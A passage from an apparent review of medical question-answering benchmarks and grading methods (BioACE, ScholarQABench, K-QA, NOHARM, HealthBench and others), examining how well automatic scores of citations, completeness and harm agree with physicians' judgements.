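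For citations, 68% of the expert labels are "supports", so calling every citation supporting gives a precision of 0.68, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.81, slightly better than the best model's 0.79. This comparison assumes that the paper's F1 refers to the supporting label. The paper's discussion suggests it does, because it explains that some methods got their best F1 by accepting almost everything. The best model is still of some use, since about 79% of the citations it accepts support their sentences, compared with 68% when every citation is accepted. But an F1 of 0.79 suggests a larger improvement than that.

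The score of 51 for matching facts is harder to interpret. BioACE uses a language model to list the facts in an answer, then counts one of these facts as matching an expert's fact if their embeddings are similar enough. Gupta and colleagues don't describe any human record of which facts match. The 51 therefore appears to measure how many facts the software paired up, and a more lenient matcher would score higher without being more accurate. Consistent with this, the embedding model with the lowest F1, 41, produced the ranking of the 30 systems closest to the experts' ranking.

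### Rankings from one year to the next

BioACE had mixed results in its first test at ranking systems, and the 2025 round tests it again on new ones. Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, describe a round with 30 new questions, a limit of 250 words per answer and a collection of 26.8 million abstracts. Experts finished grading 17 systems, which BioACE also scored. The overview publishes both sets of scores but no correlations between them, so those in the last column below were calculated from the published scores. All the figures are Spearman correlations with the experts' ranking.

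| Automatic score | 30 systems, 2024 | 17 systems, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of experts' facts | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Share of sentences that are required | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Sentences with a supporting citation | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Citations that support their sentence | 0.38 to 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Citations that contradict their sentence | 0.25 to 0.40 | 0.05 |

The correlation for recall, BioACE's most promising result in 2024, fell by more than half in 2025. If the automatic and expert rankings were unrelated, 17 systems would still produce a correlation of 0.38 or higher about one time in fifteen. Several very weak systems probably inflated the 2024 correlation, because any reasonable measure would rank them last. In 2025 the automatic recall of the 17 systems ranged only from 32% to 40%, so small errors could change their order. A system built on GPT-5 ranked first for recall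 by the experts' grades and twelfth by BioACE's. The experts' recall also depends on the automatic grouping of sentences, which may account for some of the disagreement.

For citation support, by contrast, the ranking went from poor to very good, but the automatic scores were much too high. The average support rate was 89% by the automatic labels and 63% by the experts' labels. For one system, the rates were 77% and 29%. As with GPT-4.1's overly high marks at TREC, the scores aren't safe to use as a pass mark even when the ranking is good.

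The automatic labels agreed even less with the experts on contradictions. On average, 3.3% of a system's citations contradicted the sentence they were attached to according to the experts, compared with 1.2% according to the automatic labels. For the system with the most contradictions by the experts' count, the figures were 6.5% and 0.5%.

BioACE's term "completeness" is also misleading. It means the share of an answer's sentences that a model labels as required, which is called precision in BioGen. An answer with one required sentence and nothing else would score 100%. The 2025 overview states that these completeness scores align with the experts' recall, but the rank correlation between them is only 0.17. The system with the highest automatic completeness, 89%, had the lowest recall of all 17 systems when experts' required sentences were the standard.

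The 2025 round also gave systems a sentence from an earlier answer and asked them to find new abstracts that support it and others that contradict it. Experts checked 244 abstracts for ten questions. The best precision was 68% for supporting abstracts, counting partial support, but only 8% for contradicting ones, achieved by the organisers' own simple baseline. These figures are probably too low, because experts didn't check every abstract that the systems proposed, and there may be few abstracts that contradict sentences experts had already vetted.

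### An F1 of 97 for correctness

Small models did unexpectedly better than large ones on BioACE's correctness test, in which a model labels an answer sentence, shown with a passage of evidence, as correct or incorrect. Four BERT-type language models trained for this task reached an F1 of about 97. No prompted large model scored above 58, and Llama-3.3-70B, which did best on citations, scored 38.

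The way the examples were built probably explains much of this. For a correct example, Gupta and colleagues paired an answer sentence with the passage that graders had marked as its evidence. For an incorrect one, they kept the answer sentence but replaced the passage with the three-sentence extract that best matched the words of the question, excluding the marked evidence. So the "incorrect" examples contain no deliberately false statements. A model that classifies every example correctly has learned to match sentences with passages, but it might still accept a dose that is wrong by a factor of ten.

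The replacement passages are on the right topic, which makes this harder than spotting text from another question. But the two kinds of passage also differ in ways unrelated to support. The graders' passages have a median length of 29 words and punctuation marks, while three sentences from a medical abstract usually run to about twice that. A trained classifier could learn to prefer short passages without using the answer sentence. Even a support vector machine, a much older kind of classifier, reached 79. An easy control would be to hide the answer sentence and train the classifier again, but the BioACE paper doesn't report one. If the F1 stayed near 97, that would show the classifier didn't need the answer to reach its verdicts.

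The low scores of the large models are suspect too. A grader needed to mark only one passage as evidence, so another passage could support the sentence just as well and still count as incorrect. A model that correctly judged such a passage as supporting the sentence would lose points. Llama-3.3-70B did worse than random guessing, which is strange because it had an F1 of 77 on real citations, a very similar task. Three of the large models scored 33 or 34 after further training, about what a program would get by giving the same answer every time. Their training seems to have failed, so these scores are weak evidence of how well large models can judge correctness.

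When nobody has picked the evidence in advance, BioACE retrieves up to 100 abstracts, splits them into passages and marks a sentence correct if the classifier accepts it with any one passage. This gives a false sentence many chances to pass. If the classifier wrongly accepted 3% of unrelated passages, independently of each other, a false sentence checked against 100 of them would have a 95% chance of passing (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). In the experiments, correctness scores did rise as BioACE retrieved more abstracts. In the 2025 round, all 64 systems that BioACE scored, including the baseline, got between 60% and 71% for correctness, although their other scores varied widely.

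Planting errors in the answer sentences, instead of swapping the evidence, would test more directly whether the classifier can detect false statements.

### ScholarQABench

BioGen covers questions from the public, and its systems work only from abstracts. Researchers often ask questions that no single paper answers, and *ScholarQABench* tests systems on these. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *OpenScholar*, along with a system of the same name that searches 45 million open-access papers and writes an answer with citations. *Nature* has since accepted the study (Ai2, *Now in Nature*, 2026), but the figures here are from the 2024 preprint.

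Its four new sets have 2,967 questions, all written by people with doctorates or on their way to one:

| Field | Questions | What experts supplied | What is scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 100 | A rubric for each question | Content and citations |
| Biomedicine | 1,451 | Questions only | Citations |
| Neuroscience | 1,308 | Questions only | Citations |
| Computer science, physics and biomedicine | 108 | A full answer with citations | Citations, organisation, coverage and relevance |

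In ScholarQABench, 93% of the questions test only citations, because writing answers was too expensive. An expert spent almost an hour on each of the 108 full answers. For most of biomedicine, then, the benchmark can show that sources support an answer but not that the answer is complete. The benchmark also reuses three older sets of questions about single papers, and one of those sets uses ROUGE-L to score answers.

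The computer science rubrics list the "key ingredients" of a good answer, 4.4 per question on average, divided into must-haves and nice-to-haves and supported by quotations from papers. A GPT-4 model grades the answer. The ingredients make up 60% of the score, and general qualities such as length, expertise and the use of citations make up the other 40%. High general marks can therefore make up for missing ingredients. An answer with perfect general marks and half of the ingredient marks scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70, the same as an answer with every ingredient and a quarter of the general marks (0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 = 0.70), although most researchers would prefer the second.

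Two experts also wrote separate rubrics for the same ten questions, and Asai and colleagues scored four systems' answers with each. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.79, but at only 0.60 without the general qualities that are the same in every rubric. The 0.79 figure therefore overstates how well the experts' own choices of ingredients agreed, and ten questions are a small sample.

Asai and colleagues also mention as a weakness that the rubrics often require background the question doesn't strictly need. Language models are good at providing background, so they can gain points without answering the question better. The rubrics date from July 2024, and researchers using the benchmark are supposed to leave out later papers, so an answer can't earn credit for citing a new result that overturns an old one.

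### Citations that exist and citations that fit

ScholarQABench combines citation precision and citation recall into one F1 score. It checks each sentence separately, so a sentence loses credit if its source is cited only in the next one. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the scoring too strict.

They also looked for cited papers that don't exist:

| System | Invented, computer science | Invented, biomedicine |
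|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 95% |
| OpenScholar 8B | 0% | 0% |

The first three had to name papers from memory, while OpenScholar cites passages it has just retrieved, so its zero results from the design and is weak evidence about the model. A system that searches can still fail to support its claims, as in the cardiology reviews, where very few of the errors were invented papers. On the computer science questions, OpenScholar's citation F1 was 48 with its own small model and 40 with GPT-4o, even though none of the small model's papers were invented.

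Those two versions also show why content and citations need separate scores. The GPT-4o version scored higher on content under the rubrics, 58 against 51, but had worse citations. A laboratory that chose between them by content alone would get the system whose statements are harder to confirm.

### A judge model, expert marks and expert preferences

For the 108 questions with full answers, the judge model Prometheus scored organisation, coverage and relevance from 1 to 5. Sixteen experts scored the same three qualities and also compared each machine-written answer with the human-written one. According to Asai and colleagues, the judge's scores often agree with the experts' rankings, most closely on organisation and coverage. The averages in the table, which combine the three qualities, show this agreement less clearly.

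| System | Judge's average | Experts' average | Experts preferred it to the human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 4.01 | 4.40 | 32% |
| OpenScholar 8B | 4.12 | 4.04 | 51% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 4.51 | 4.38 | 70% |

The judge ranks the systems in the same order as the experts' preferences, but GPT-4o without search ranks first on the experts' marks. The marks are weaker evidence here because they aren't comparable across pairings. Experts gave the human answers about 4.2 for organisation when they read them beside GPT-4o's, and about 3.7 when they read them beside those of OpenScholar with GPT-4o, so an answer's mark evidently depended on the answer it was paired with or on which expert marked it. A direct choice between two answers avoids this problem. With only three systems, though, the judge could easily have matched the preferences by chance.

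OpenScholar's answers were also at least twice as long as the human ones, and people may favour longer answers. Asai and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o shorten 50 of them to about 330 words, close to the human average. Experts preferred the shortened answers to the human ones, or called a tie, in 75% of cases, compared with 77% for the full answers, so length explains little of the result.

A win rate of 70% is good evidence that researchers find the answers useful and broad, but it doesn't show that the cited papers support those answers. In a sample of 59 written explanations of the experts' preferences, 29% gave coverage as a reason and only 9% mentioned citations. The experts spent about five minutes on each comparison, which isn't enough time to open many papers.

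### Findings that grow in the retelling

A summary of research can also go wrong in a way that most citation checks aren't built to catch. It reports a real finding from a real paper and leaves out the limits on it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often this happens. They had ten language models summarise 200 abstracts from leading journals and 100 full medical articles, which gave 4,900 summaries, and looked for three ways of widening a conclusion:

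- a statement about the people in a study becomes a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective";
- the past tense becomes the present, so that a result from one sample reads as a general fact;
- a description becomes a recommendation.

For the full articles, the human comparison was the summaries that experts write for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad conclusion compared with the experts' summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles on this measure.

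The paper's abstract calls this "nearly five times more likely", which overstates it, because 4.85 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 40% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, the odds would be 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 3.23 for the models' summaries, or a probability of 76%. They would then be about twice as likely to have one, which is still a large difference.

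Of the 100 original medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o summarized all 100, 65 summaries had one after a plain request, and 80 did after a request that warned against inaccuracies. Across the models, the warning nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut those odds by 76%. The three Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, while several newer models did worse than older ones. All ten models are now out of date, so the rates don't apply to current systems.

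Peters and Chin-Yee measured how faithful the summaries were to the original text and did not assess whether the evidence justified a broader conclusion. Some of the changes they counted are harmless, such as rewriting "the vaccine prevented infection" as "the vaccine prevents infection" after several large trials. The share of summaries that would mislead a doctor is therefore probably smaller than the share they flagged.

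A claim check can miss an answer that states a finding more broadly than its source does. Suppose an abstract reports, "In 84 men aged 65 to 80 with mild hypertension, drug X may have lowered blood pressure over 12 weeks," and an answer cites it for the claim "Drug X lowers blood pressure in older adults."

| | Abstract | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 84 men aged 65 to 80 with mild hypertension | Older adults |
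| Certainty | May have lowered | Lowers |
| Duration | 12 weeks | No limit |

Under BioGen's rule, a grader could reasonably label the abstract as supporting, because one of its sentences supports the claim that the drug lowers blood pressure in older people and none contradicts it. The answer's only claim is then supported and its only citation is good, so precision, citation precision and citation recall are all 1. If the list of required facts includes "drug X lowers blood pressure", recall is also 1. But the trial included no women, and a 70-year-old woman would not learn that from the answer.

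Searching for more evidence may not help. If nobody has tested the drug in women, a checker that looks for papers contradicting the claim will find none. A stricter judge has to compare the two sentences on who was studied, what happened, for how long and how sure the researchers were. The score that Wang and colleagues built for medical reviews compared patients, treatments and outcomes, but not certainty.

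Testers can measure the weakness by planting errors in sentences that experts have confirmed as fully supported. They would delete the population from some, change "may" to "does" in others, and count how many of the altered sentences the check still accepts. Both edits leave nearly every word in place and introduce no new fact, so a check that catches invented claims could still miss most of these errors.

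## Completeness as coverage of required facts and actions: K-QA, MedFactEval and NOHARM

Checks on claims and citations can't detect what an answer leaves out. Counting omissions first requires a list of what a good answer needs, such as the four required facts in the warfarin example.

Voorhees set out this method for search systems in 2003, according to *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024). An assessor lists facts, each small enough to judge as either present in a response or absent, and marks those that a good response must include as vital. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes a 2006 refinement in which several assessors vote and a fact's importance depends on how many choose it.

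### Must-have and nice-to-have statements

Manes, Ronn and colleagues (2024), in *K-QA*, applied the idea to patients. They collected 1,212 questions that people had asked doctors on K Health, an online clinic, and had the company's physicians answer 201 of them. Six other doctors split the answers into 1,589 statements, starting from splits that GPT-4 proposed. They labelled 892 statements "must have", meaning that a patient needs to hear them, and 697 "nice to have". K-QA has two scores:

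- comprehensiveness = must-have statements that the answer conveys ÷ all must-have statements;
- hallucination rate = the number of listed statements, of either kind, that the answer contradicts.

Suppose a patient asks about taking Buspar, an anxiety drug, with the antidepressant Zoloft. A must-have statement warns that the combination may raise the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. An answer scores lower on comprehensiveness if it leaves out this risk. If it says there are no known major interactions, as one model's did, it is also counted as contradicting the statement.

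The hallucination rate can't detect every false statement. If an answer includes a made-up side effect that the physicians' answer doesn't cover, it contradicts nothing on the list and doesn't affect the score. A blank answer gets a perfect hallucination rate but a comprehensiveness of 0, so the two scores are only useful together.

| System | Comprehensiveness | Contradictions per 100 questions | Questions answered |
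|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56.2% | 27.9 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 with retrieval | 50.5% | 17.9 | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | 57.5% | 23.9 | 100% |
| GPT-4 with retrieval | 52.2% | 22.9 | 91.5% |
| GPT-4 with three example answers | 67.7% | 25.4 | 100% |

The models scored lower on completeness with retrieval, at least partly because they refused more questions and a refusal counts as zero. Dividing each score by the share of questions answered gives 56.7% for GPT-3.5 and 57.0% for GPT-4, almost the same as without retrieval. The answers they gave therefore seem to have been about as complete as before. But if the models refused the harder questions, retrieval may still have made answers to comparable questions less complete.

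The 67.7% was the best result in 2024, and all these models are now obsolete. Long answers could still omit required facts. Google's Bard averaged 242 words per answer, compared with the physicians' 88, but included 62.5% of the must-have statements.

GPT-4 also did the grading. On 398 statements, it matched the majority verdict of three physicians 83.0% of the time, while pairs of physicians agreed 83.2% of the time (kappa 0.70). Manes and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 performs comparably to physicians. But as with SourceCheckup, the two figures aren't directly comparable, because one measures agreement with a majority and the other measures agreement between individuals.

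### Weighting each fact

Two labels are a coarse measure of importance, and 400 hours of physicians' time for 201 answers is expensive. In April 2026, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, proposed a graded version that needs no experts:

1. Search Wikipedia or Google for documents about the question.
2. Have a language model extract short facts from them, and merge the near-duplicates.
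3. Have a model judge rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps answer the question) and for salience (how central it is to the topic).
4. Convert each rating to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4. A fact's importance is α × relevance + β × salience, where α and β set the balance between the two.
5. Keep the most important facts as the reference list, and have the judge decide which of them the answer covers.

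Plain recall counts every listed fact equally. Weighted recall divides the total importance of the covered facts by the total importance of all listed facts. The table applies this to the warfarin question from the start of the report, with invented ratings and α and β both set to 1.

| Fact | Relevance | Salience | Importance | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol is safe to take with warfarin | 5 | 5 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Yes | Yes |
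| Ibuprofen increases the chance of bleeding | 4 | 5 | 0.75 + 1 = 1.75 | Yes | No |
| Paracetamol is also called acetaminophen | 3 | 2 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | No | No |
| Warfarin was first sold as rat poison | 1 | 2 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | No | Yes |

Both answers cover two of the four facts, so their plain recall is 0.50. Weighted recall is 3.75/4.75 = 0.79 for answer A and 2.25/4.75 = 0.47 for answer B, which includes a piece of history instead of the warning.

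Jafari and colleagues tested six mostly small models on three sets of prompts. These are averages of their unweighted results:

| Prompts | Precision | Recall | Precision minus recall, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 11% | 7% | 3.0 to 5.1 points |
| LongForm (varied writing tasks) | 25% | 7% | 14.5 to 26.2 points |
| LongFact (questions on 38 topics) | 35% | 37% | −15.8 to 5.6 points |

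According to the paper's abstract, current models are substantially better on precision than on recall. This is true on LongForm, but on biographies the gap is only a few points, and on LongFact three of the six models did better on recall. The absolute figures also look too low. Llama-3.1-8B's precision on biographies is 8% here, compared with 35% in Amatya and colleagues' study, which suggests that the search found too little evidence. The same search supplies the reference facts, so the recall figures are also doubtful.

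The automatic list may also omit advice that patients need, because the model extracting the facts is instructed to choose something new or unusual and to avoid general statements that apply to many things. "See a doctor if the bleeding doesn't stop" is such a statement, but it may be the part of the answer a patient needs most. Jafari and colleagues don't report comparing their lists or ratings with those of human experts.

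### Three facts per discharge summary

Clinicians who know a patient can name the facts that matter. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026) uses this to evaluate discharge summaries, which tell a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital. For each of 30 patients at Stanford, senior physicians read the original human-written summary and picked three key facts, such as a new diagnosis, a change of treatment or a follow-up appointment. A model could suggest facts for the physicians to edit or reject.

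Ten language models then read each machine-written summary and decided by majority vote whether each key fact was present. They voted separately on whether the summary contradicted the fact. By this measure, GPT-4o included 48% of the key facts when it wrote a summary from a single prompt, and 65% when it worked through the patient's notes one at a time and revised its draft.

To test the jury, seven physicians judged the same facts in 60 summaries, half written with GPT-4o and half with DeepSeek-R1.

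| Summaries written with | Jury against majority of seven physicians (kappa) | Jury's lead over a single physician |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.81 | 15 points (95% interval −1 to 29) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.75 | 2 points (95% interval −11 to 15) |

The average physician reached a kappa of 0.67 on the GPT-4o summaries against the majority of the other six. The interval for the jury's lead includes zero, so the result supports treating the jury as roughly equal to one physician, not as better. Grolleau and colleagues decided in advance to accept a jury that was at most 10 points worse. They report a P value below 0.001 for both sets of summaries, but the interval for DeepSeek-R1 extends past that limit and implies a P value of about 0.035.

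This is good evidence that models can find a given fact in a summary, but it doesn't show that three facts are enough. A summary that included all three but omitted a new penicillin allergy would still score 3/3. The physicians also picked the facts from the original summary, so they were unlikely to list anything its author had forgotten. Grolleau and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses omissions of unlisted facts and that the choice of facts is subjective, but they didn't measure how often two physicians would choose the same three.

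The reported kappas measure agreement only on whether facts were present. The jury also found that summaries contradicted 10% to 25% of the facts, depending on the system. The support for those verdicts comes from a manual review rather than a comparison with the seven physicians. In one case, a summary described a switch from one anticoagulant to another as starting the second, which hides that the patient had already been on treatment.

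### Scoring actions by the harm they could do

A consultation needs a list of actions as well as facts, and some possible actions are dangerous. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models omit necessary actions or recommend harmful ones. The figures here come from the paper's latest version (2026).

The cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice and the specialist replies from the patient's record. The team chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and altered details to protect the patients. Specialists also approved ten variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the advice. (All the models did worse on the variants.)

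Eight language models proposed 17,278 good and bad actions for these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Physicians merged duplicates, leaving 4,249 options, about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every option from 1 to 9.

| Rating | Meaning | What counts as an error | Severity and weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9 | Should be recommended | Leaving it out | Mild 1, moderate 8, severe 24 |
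| 4 to 6 | Uncertain | Neither | One third |
| 3, 2, 1 | Should not be recommended | Recommending it | Mild 1, moderate 8, severe 24 |

Recall is the total weight of the appropriate actions that a plan includes, divided by the total weight of all the appropriate actions for the case. Suppose a case has four appropriate actions whose weights add up to 34. Omitting one would be a severe error, omitting another would be a moderate error, and omitting either of the other two would be a mild error. A plan that omits only the severe one, which has a weight of 24, covers three of the four actions but has a recall of 10/34 = 0.29. A plan that includes only that action has a recall of 24/34 = 0.71. In *Beyond Precision*, by contrast, a fact with top ratings counts only twice as much as one rated 3 on both scales.

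Precision uses the same weights and falls when a plan recommends something harmful. The main score is the F1 of precision and recall. An action that is right except for its dose or duration gets half credit. The team chose these weights because the ranking of models stayed stable at nearby values, so the weight of 24 doesn't mean that severe harm is estimated to be 24 times as bad as mild harm.

The physicians' ratings of the appropriate and inappropriate actions were concordant 95.5% of the time, but ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as concordant even though they correspond to weights of 1, 8 and 24. NOHARM partly addresses this by counting an error as severe only if all three physicians did. If two physicians give an action a 9 and the third gives it an 8, its weight falls from 24 to 8. This rule makes the rates of severe harm conservative, at least for the actions on the list.

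### Severe harm, mostly from omission

The NOHARM study tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases drew advice with an error that could cause severe harm if a doctor followed it as written. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than that of any system tested.

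Omissions made up over 80% of the severe errors, partly because of how errors were counted. A harmful recommendation counted only if it matched an option on the list, so a dangerous idea that none of the eight models had proposed may go uncounted. The grader also often marked an action as missing when the plan implied it without stating it. These two effects are unlikely to explain a ratio of more than four omissions to every other severe error.

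The grading seems sound. Language models matched the plans to the listed actions, and on 1,410 labels their agreement with physicians had a weighted kappa of 0.804, compared with 0.784 for agreement between physicians.

The team also ran a randomised study with 101 generalist physicians in the United States. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources only, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. They still scored below leading models alone, partly because they left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. Combining the physicians' plans with all of GPT-5.4's suggestions would have produced higher scores than either achieved separately, because each had caught things the other missed.

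This comparison may underrate physicians, so it does not show that the models are safer doctors. The list of actions was developed from models' proposals and may omit sound actions that only a physician would think of. Physicians may also not write down routine counselling they would give anyway, and the grader would count it as missing. The comparison between physicians with and without AI is more trustworthy, because the same list and writing habits apply to both.

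### Mentioning an item and getting it right

A list can also mislead if graders check only whether an answer addresses each item. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 11 professional tasks, including clinical notes, diagnoses and legal summaries. For each item on an expert checklist, such as a patient's medication, one model extracted the relevant passage from the answer and another compared it with the same item in an expert's reference.

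The answers had content for over 67% of the items, but the best model's average F1 was only 26.8%. (*A rubric landscape*, the review of grading schemes, gives 33.4% for the same benchmark.) Coverage and F1 were only weakly correlated across the tasks, and negatively correlated for summaries of companies' environmental and social reports, so high coverage does not show that an answer is correct.

The F1 score is strict, though, because an item counts towards precision only if everything the model wrote for it appears in the reference. An extra true detail can make a correct entry fail, so the gap between 67% and 26.8% overstates how much of the content was false. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* recommends reporting completeness and correctness separately, which would at least make such gaps visible.

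GAMUT, a benchmark from Meta, combines them instead. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, wrote checklists for 1,813 everyday questions about photographs, mostly taken with smart glasses. A model drafted the checklists from web research and people revised them. Each check has one of four results: met, partly met, missing or contradicted. With M, P, S and C as the numbers of each,

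score = (M + 0.5P − 2C) ÷ (M + P + S + 2C).

An answer that meets seven of ten checks and misses the other three scores 0.70. If it contradicts one of those three instead of missing it, it scores 5/11, or 0.45. The final score is a weighted average over three levels of importance, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Across 14 models, answers missed 28.5% to 68.3% of the checks and contradicted only 2.6% to 11.5%. Chen and colleagues conclude that omission is the dominant failure. As in K-QA, however, the scoring does not count fabricated claims about anything outside the checklist. Many of the missed checks are also optional. If a question asks for dishes that use an ingredient and the checklist accepts any two of seven, an answer that names two passes the main check but fails five of the seven bonus checks. The finding is also based on general questions rather than clinical ones, since *A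 rubric landscape* puts the medical share of GAMUT at about 1%.

The "any two of seven" check is still a good idea for medicine, where several treatments are often acceptable. K-QA's doctors had to write such choices into one statement, for example that a patient should take either of two types of blood pressure drug but not both. A checklist that listed each drug separately would penalise a plan for not prescribing both. NOHARM's raters could mark options as equivalent alternatives.

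### Whether models miss the important items

In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) report what they call "an inversion of clinical priority". Clinicians wrote five hard cases and weighted each criterion from 1 to 5. The last column gives the range across GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Weight | Number of criteria | Share met |
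|---|---|---|
| 1 (trivial) | 10 | 80–90% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 27–45% |
| 4 | 21 | 24–38% |
| 5 (critical) | 108 | 32–42% |

The models missed most of the critical criteria, including the need to weigh labetalol's benefits against its risk for a pregnant patient with asthma. But the inversion depends on eleven easy criteria at the top of the table. Between weights 3 and 5, the share of criteria met doesn't fall as importance rises. One of the five cases also accounts for 33 of the 55 critical criteria that no model met. Ismail and colleagues kept only cases on which the models averaged below 60%.

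By contrast, 12 of the 14 models in GAMUT scored higher on the most important checks than on the middle level, and Jafari and colleagues found that models cover a few highly important facts better than the full list. The results probably differ because "important" means different things in these studies. In the general benchmarks, important facts are central to a topic, so they appear many times in training data. In the clinical cases, the critical point often depends on combining details about one patient. A developer therefore can't assume from a general benchmark that a model will include the most important warning in a clinical answer.

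### Who writes the list

Every score in this section depends on someone's judgement of which facts or actions an answer should include, and experts differ. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), two medical experts judged whether 272 model-written criteria were clinically relevant. Their agreement was 0.930 by one statistic and 0.475 by another, a gap like the one between raw agreement and kappa in *BanTMedQA*. Clinicians in *CLR-voyance* (2026) were much more selective about model-written criteria that deduct points for unsafe advice, and kept only 27 of 71 as relevant to the case.

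Specialty explains little of the disagreement among physicians, at least in HealthBench, a large set of physician-written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found no significant difference between any two specialties.

Benchmarks also differ in the length of the list. MedFactEval uses three facts so that a busy clinician can write them. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, uses 30 criteria per case because, in a pilot, shorter lists missed core content and longer ones drew attention to minor details. It weights all 30 equally, which, according to the paper, does not reflect how severe different errors are.

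*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) has one of the more careful procedures for writing criteria. Specialists among its 14 clinicians wrote the criteria, and others verified the evidence. They weighted the criteria by clinical importance and potential harm, merged those that would have scored the same claim twice, and excluded anyone with a direct conflict of interest from the final decision on a criterion. This guards against careless or biased criteria, but clinicians from similar hospitals can still overlook the same things.

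Readers of a document may want information that its writers don't think to include. *Diagnosis Documentation Done Right*, a study of German discharge summaries, found in its literature review that outpatient doctors want clear follow-up instructions for each diagnosis, which hospital doctors often leave out. If hospital doctors also choose the required facts, a summary without those instructions can be scored as complete. A hospital could reduce this risk by having the doctors who receive its summaries choose some of the required facts.

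## Physician-written rubrics: HealthBench

K-QA and MedFactEval report missing facts and contradictions as separate figures. A rubric can combine them in one score and also give points for behavior such as asking a parent how old the child is. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics this way to score replies in 5,000 health conversations. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties wrote the conversations and a separate rubric for each. The model under test writes the next reply, and GPT-4.1 checks it against one criterion at a time.

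### Points for and against

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The score for a conversation is

score = points earned ÷ total positive points available.

Suppose the rubric for the warfarin question has four criteria, and an answer meets all but the second:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Names paracetamol as the usual choice | +10 | Yes |
| Gives the limit on paracetamol | +6 | No |
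| Warns that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding | +4 | Yes |
| Calls painkiller doses of aspirin safe | −8 | Yes |

An answer meets a negative criterion when it makes the mistake described. This answer earns 10 + 4 − 8 = 6 of the 20 positive points, so it scores 0.30. Without the sentence about aspirin, it would score 14/20 = 0.70.

An answer that gave only the limit on paracetamol would also score 6/20. That answer is incomplete but safe, while the first one could cause a bleed. Readers therefore have to look at the individual criteria behind the total score to know whether a model's answers are true or complete.

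HealthBench has two kinds of criteria. Physicians wrote 34 fairly general "consensus" criteria in advance, and OpenAI attached each one to a conversation only if at least two in three clinicians agreed that it applied. The rest, about 86% of the criteria in use, each apply to a single conversation and can name particular drugs or symptoms.

### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which tests models on questions that clinicians ask at work. Its 525 tasks cover consultations about a patient's care, writing and documentation, and research. OpenAI selected them from 15,079 conversations with physicians, some of whom deliberately tried to make the model fail. GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-4.1 as the grader. The rubrics have about two criteria per task, compared with about eleven in the original.

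Another change adjusts scores for length, since a long answer has more chances to meet a positive criterion. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, uses the length-adjusted score because length can influence automated grading. The adjustment can raise the scores of short answers. In June 2026, the top entry on LLM Reference's *HealthBench*, a page that tracks published results on the original benchmark, had a raw score of 55.6 and an adjusted score of 57.0, with answers averaging 1,764 characters. These figures came from OpenAI's system card for the GPT-5.6 preview.

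The first three scores below, on a scale of 0 to 100, are OpenAI's own from April 2026, as quoted in *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026). The fourth is the top length-adjusted score in July 2026 on LLM Reference's companion page, *HealthBench Professional*.

| Who wrote the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 |

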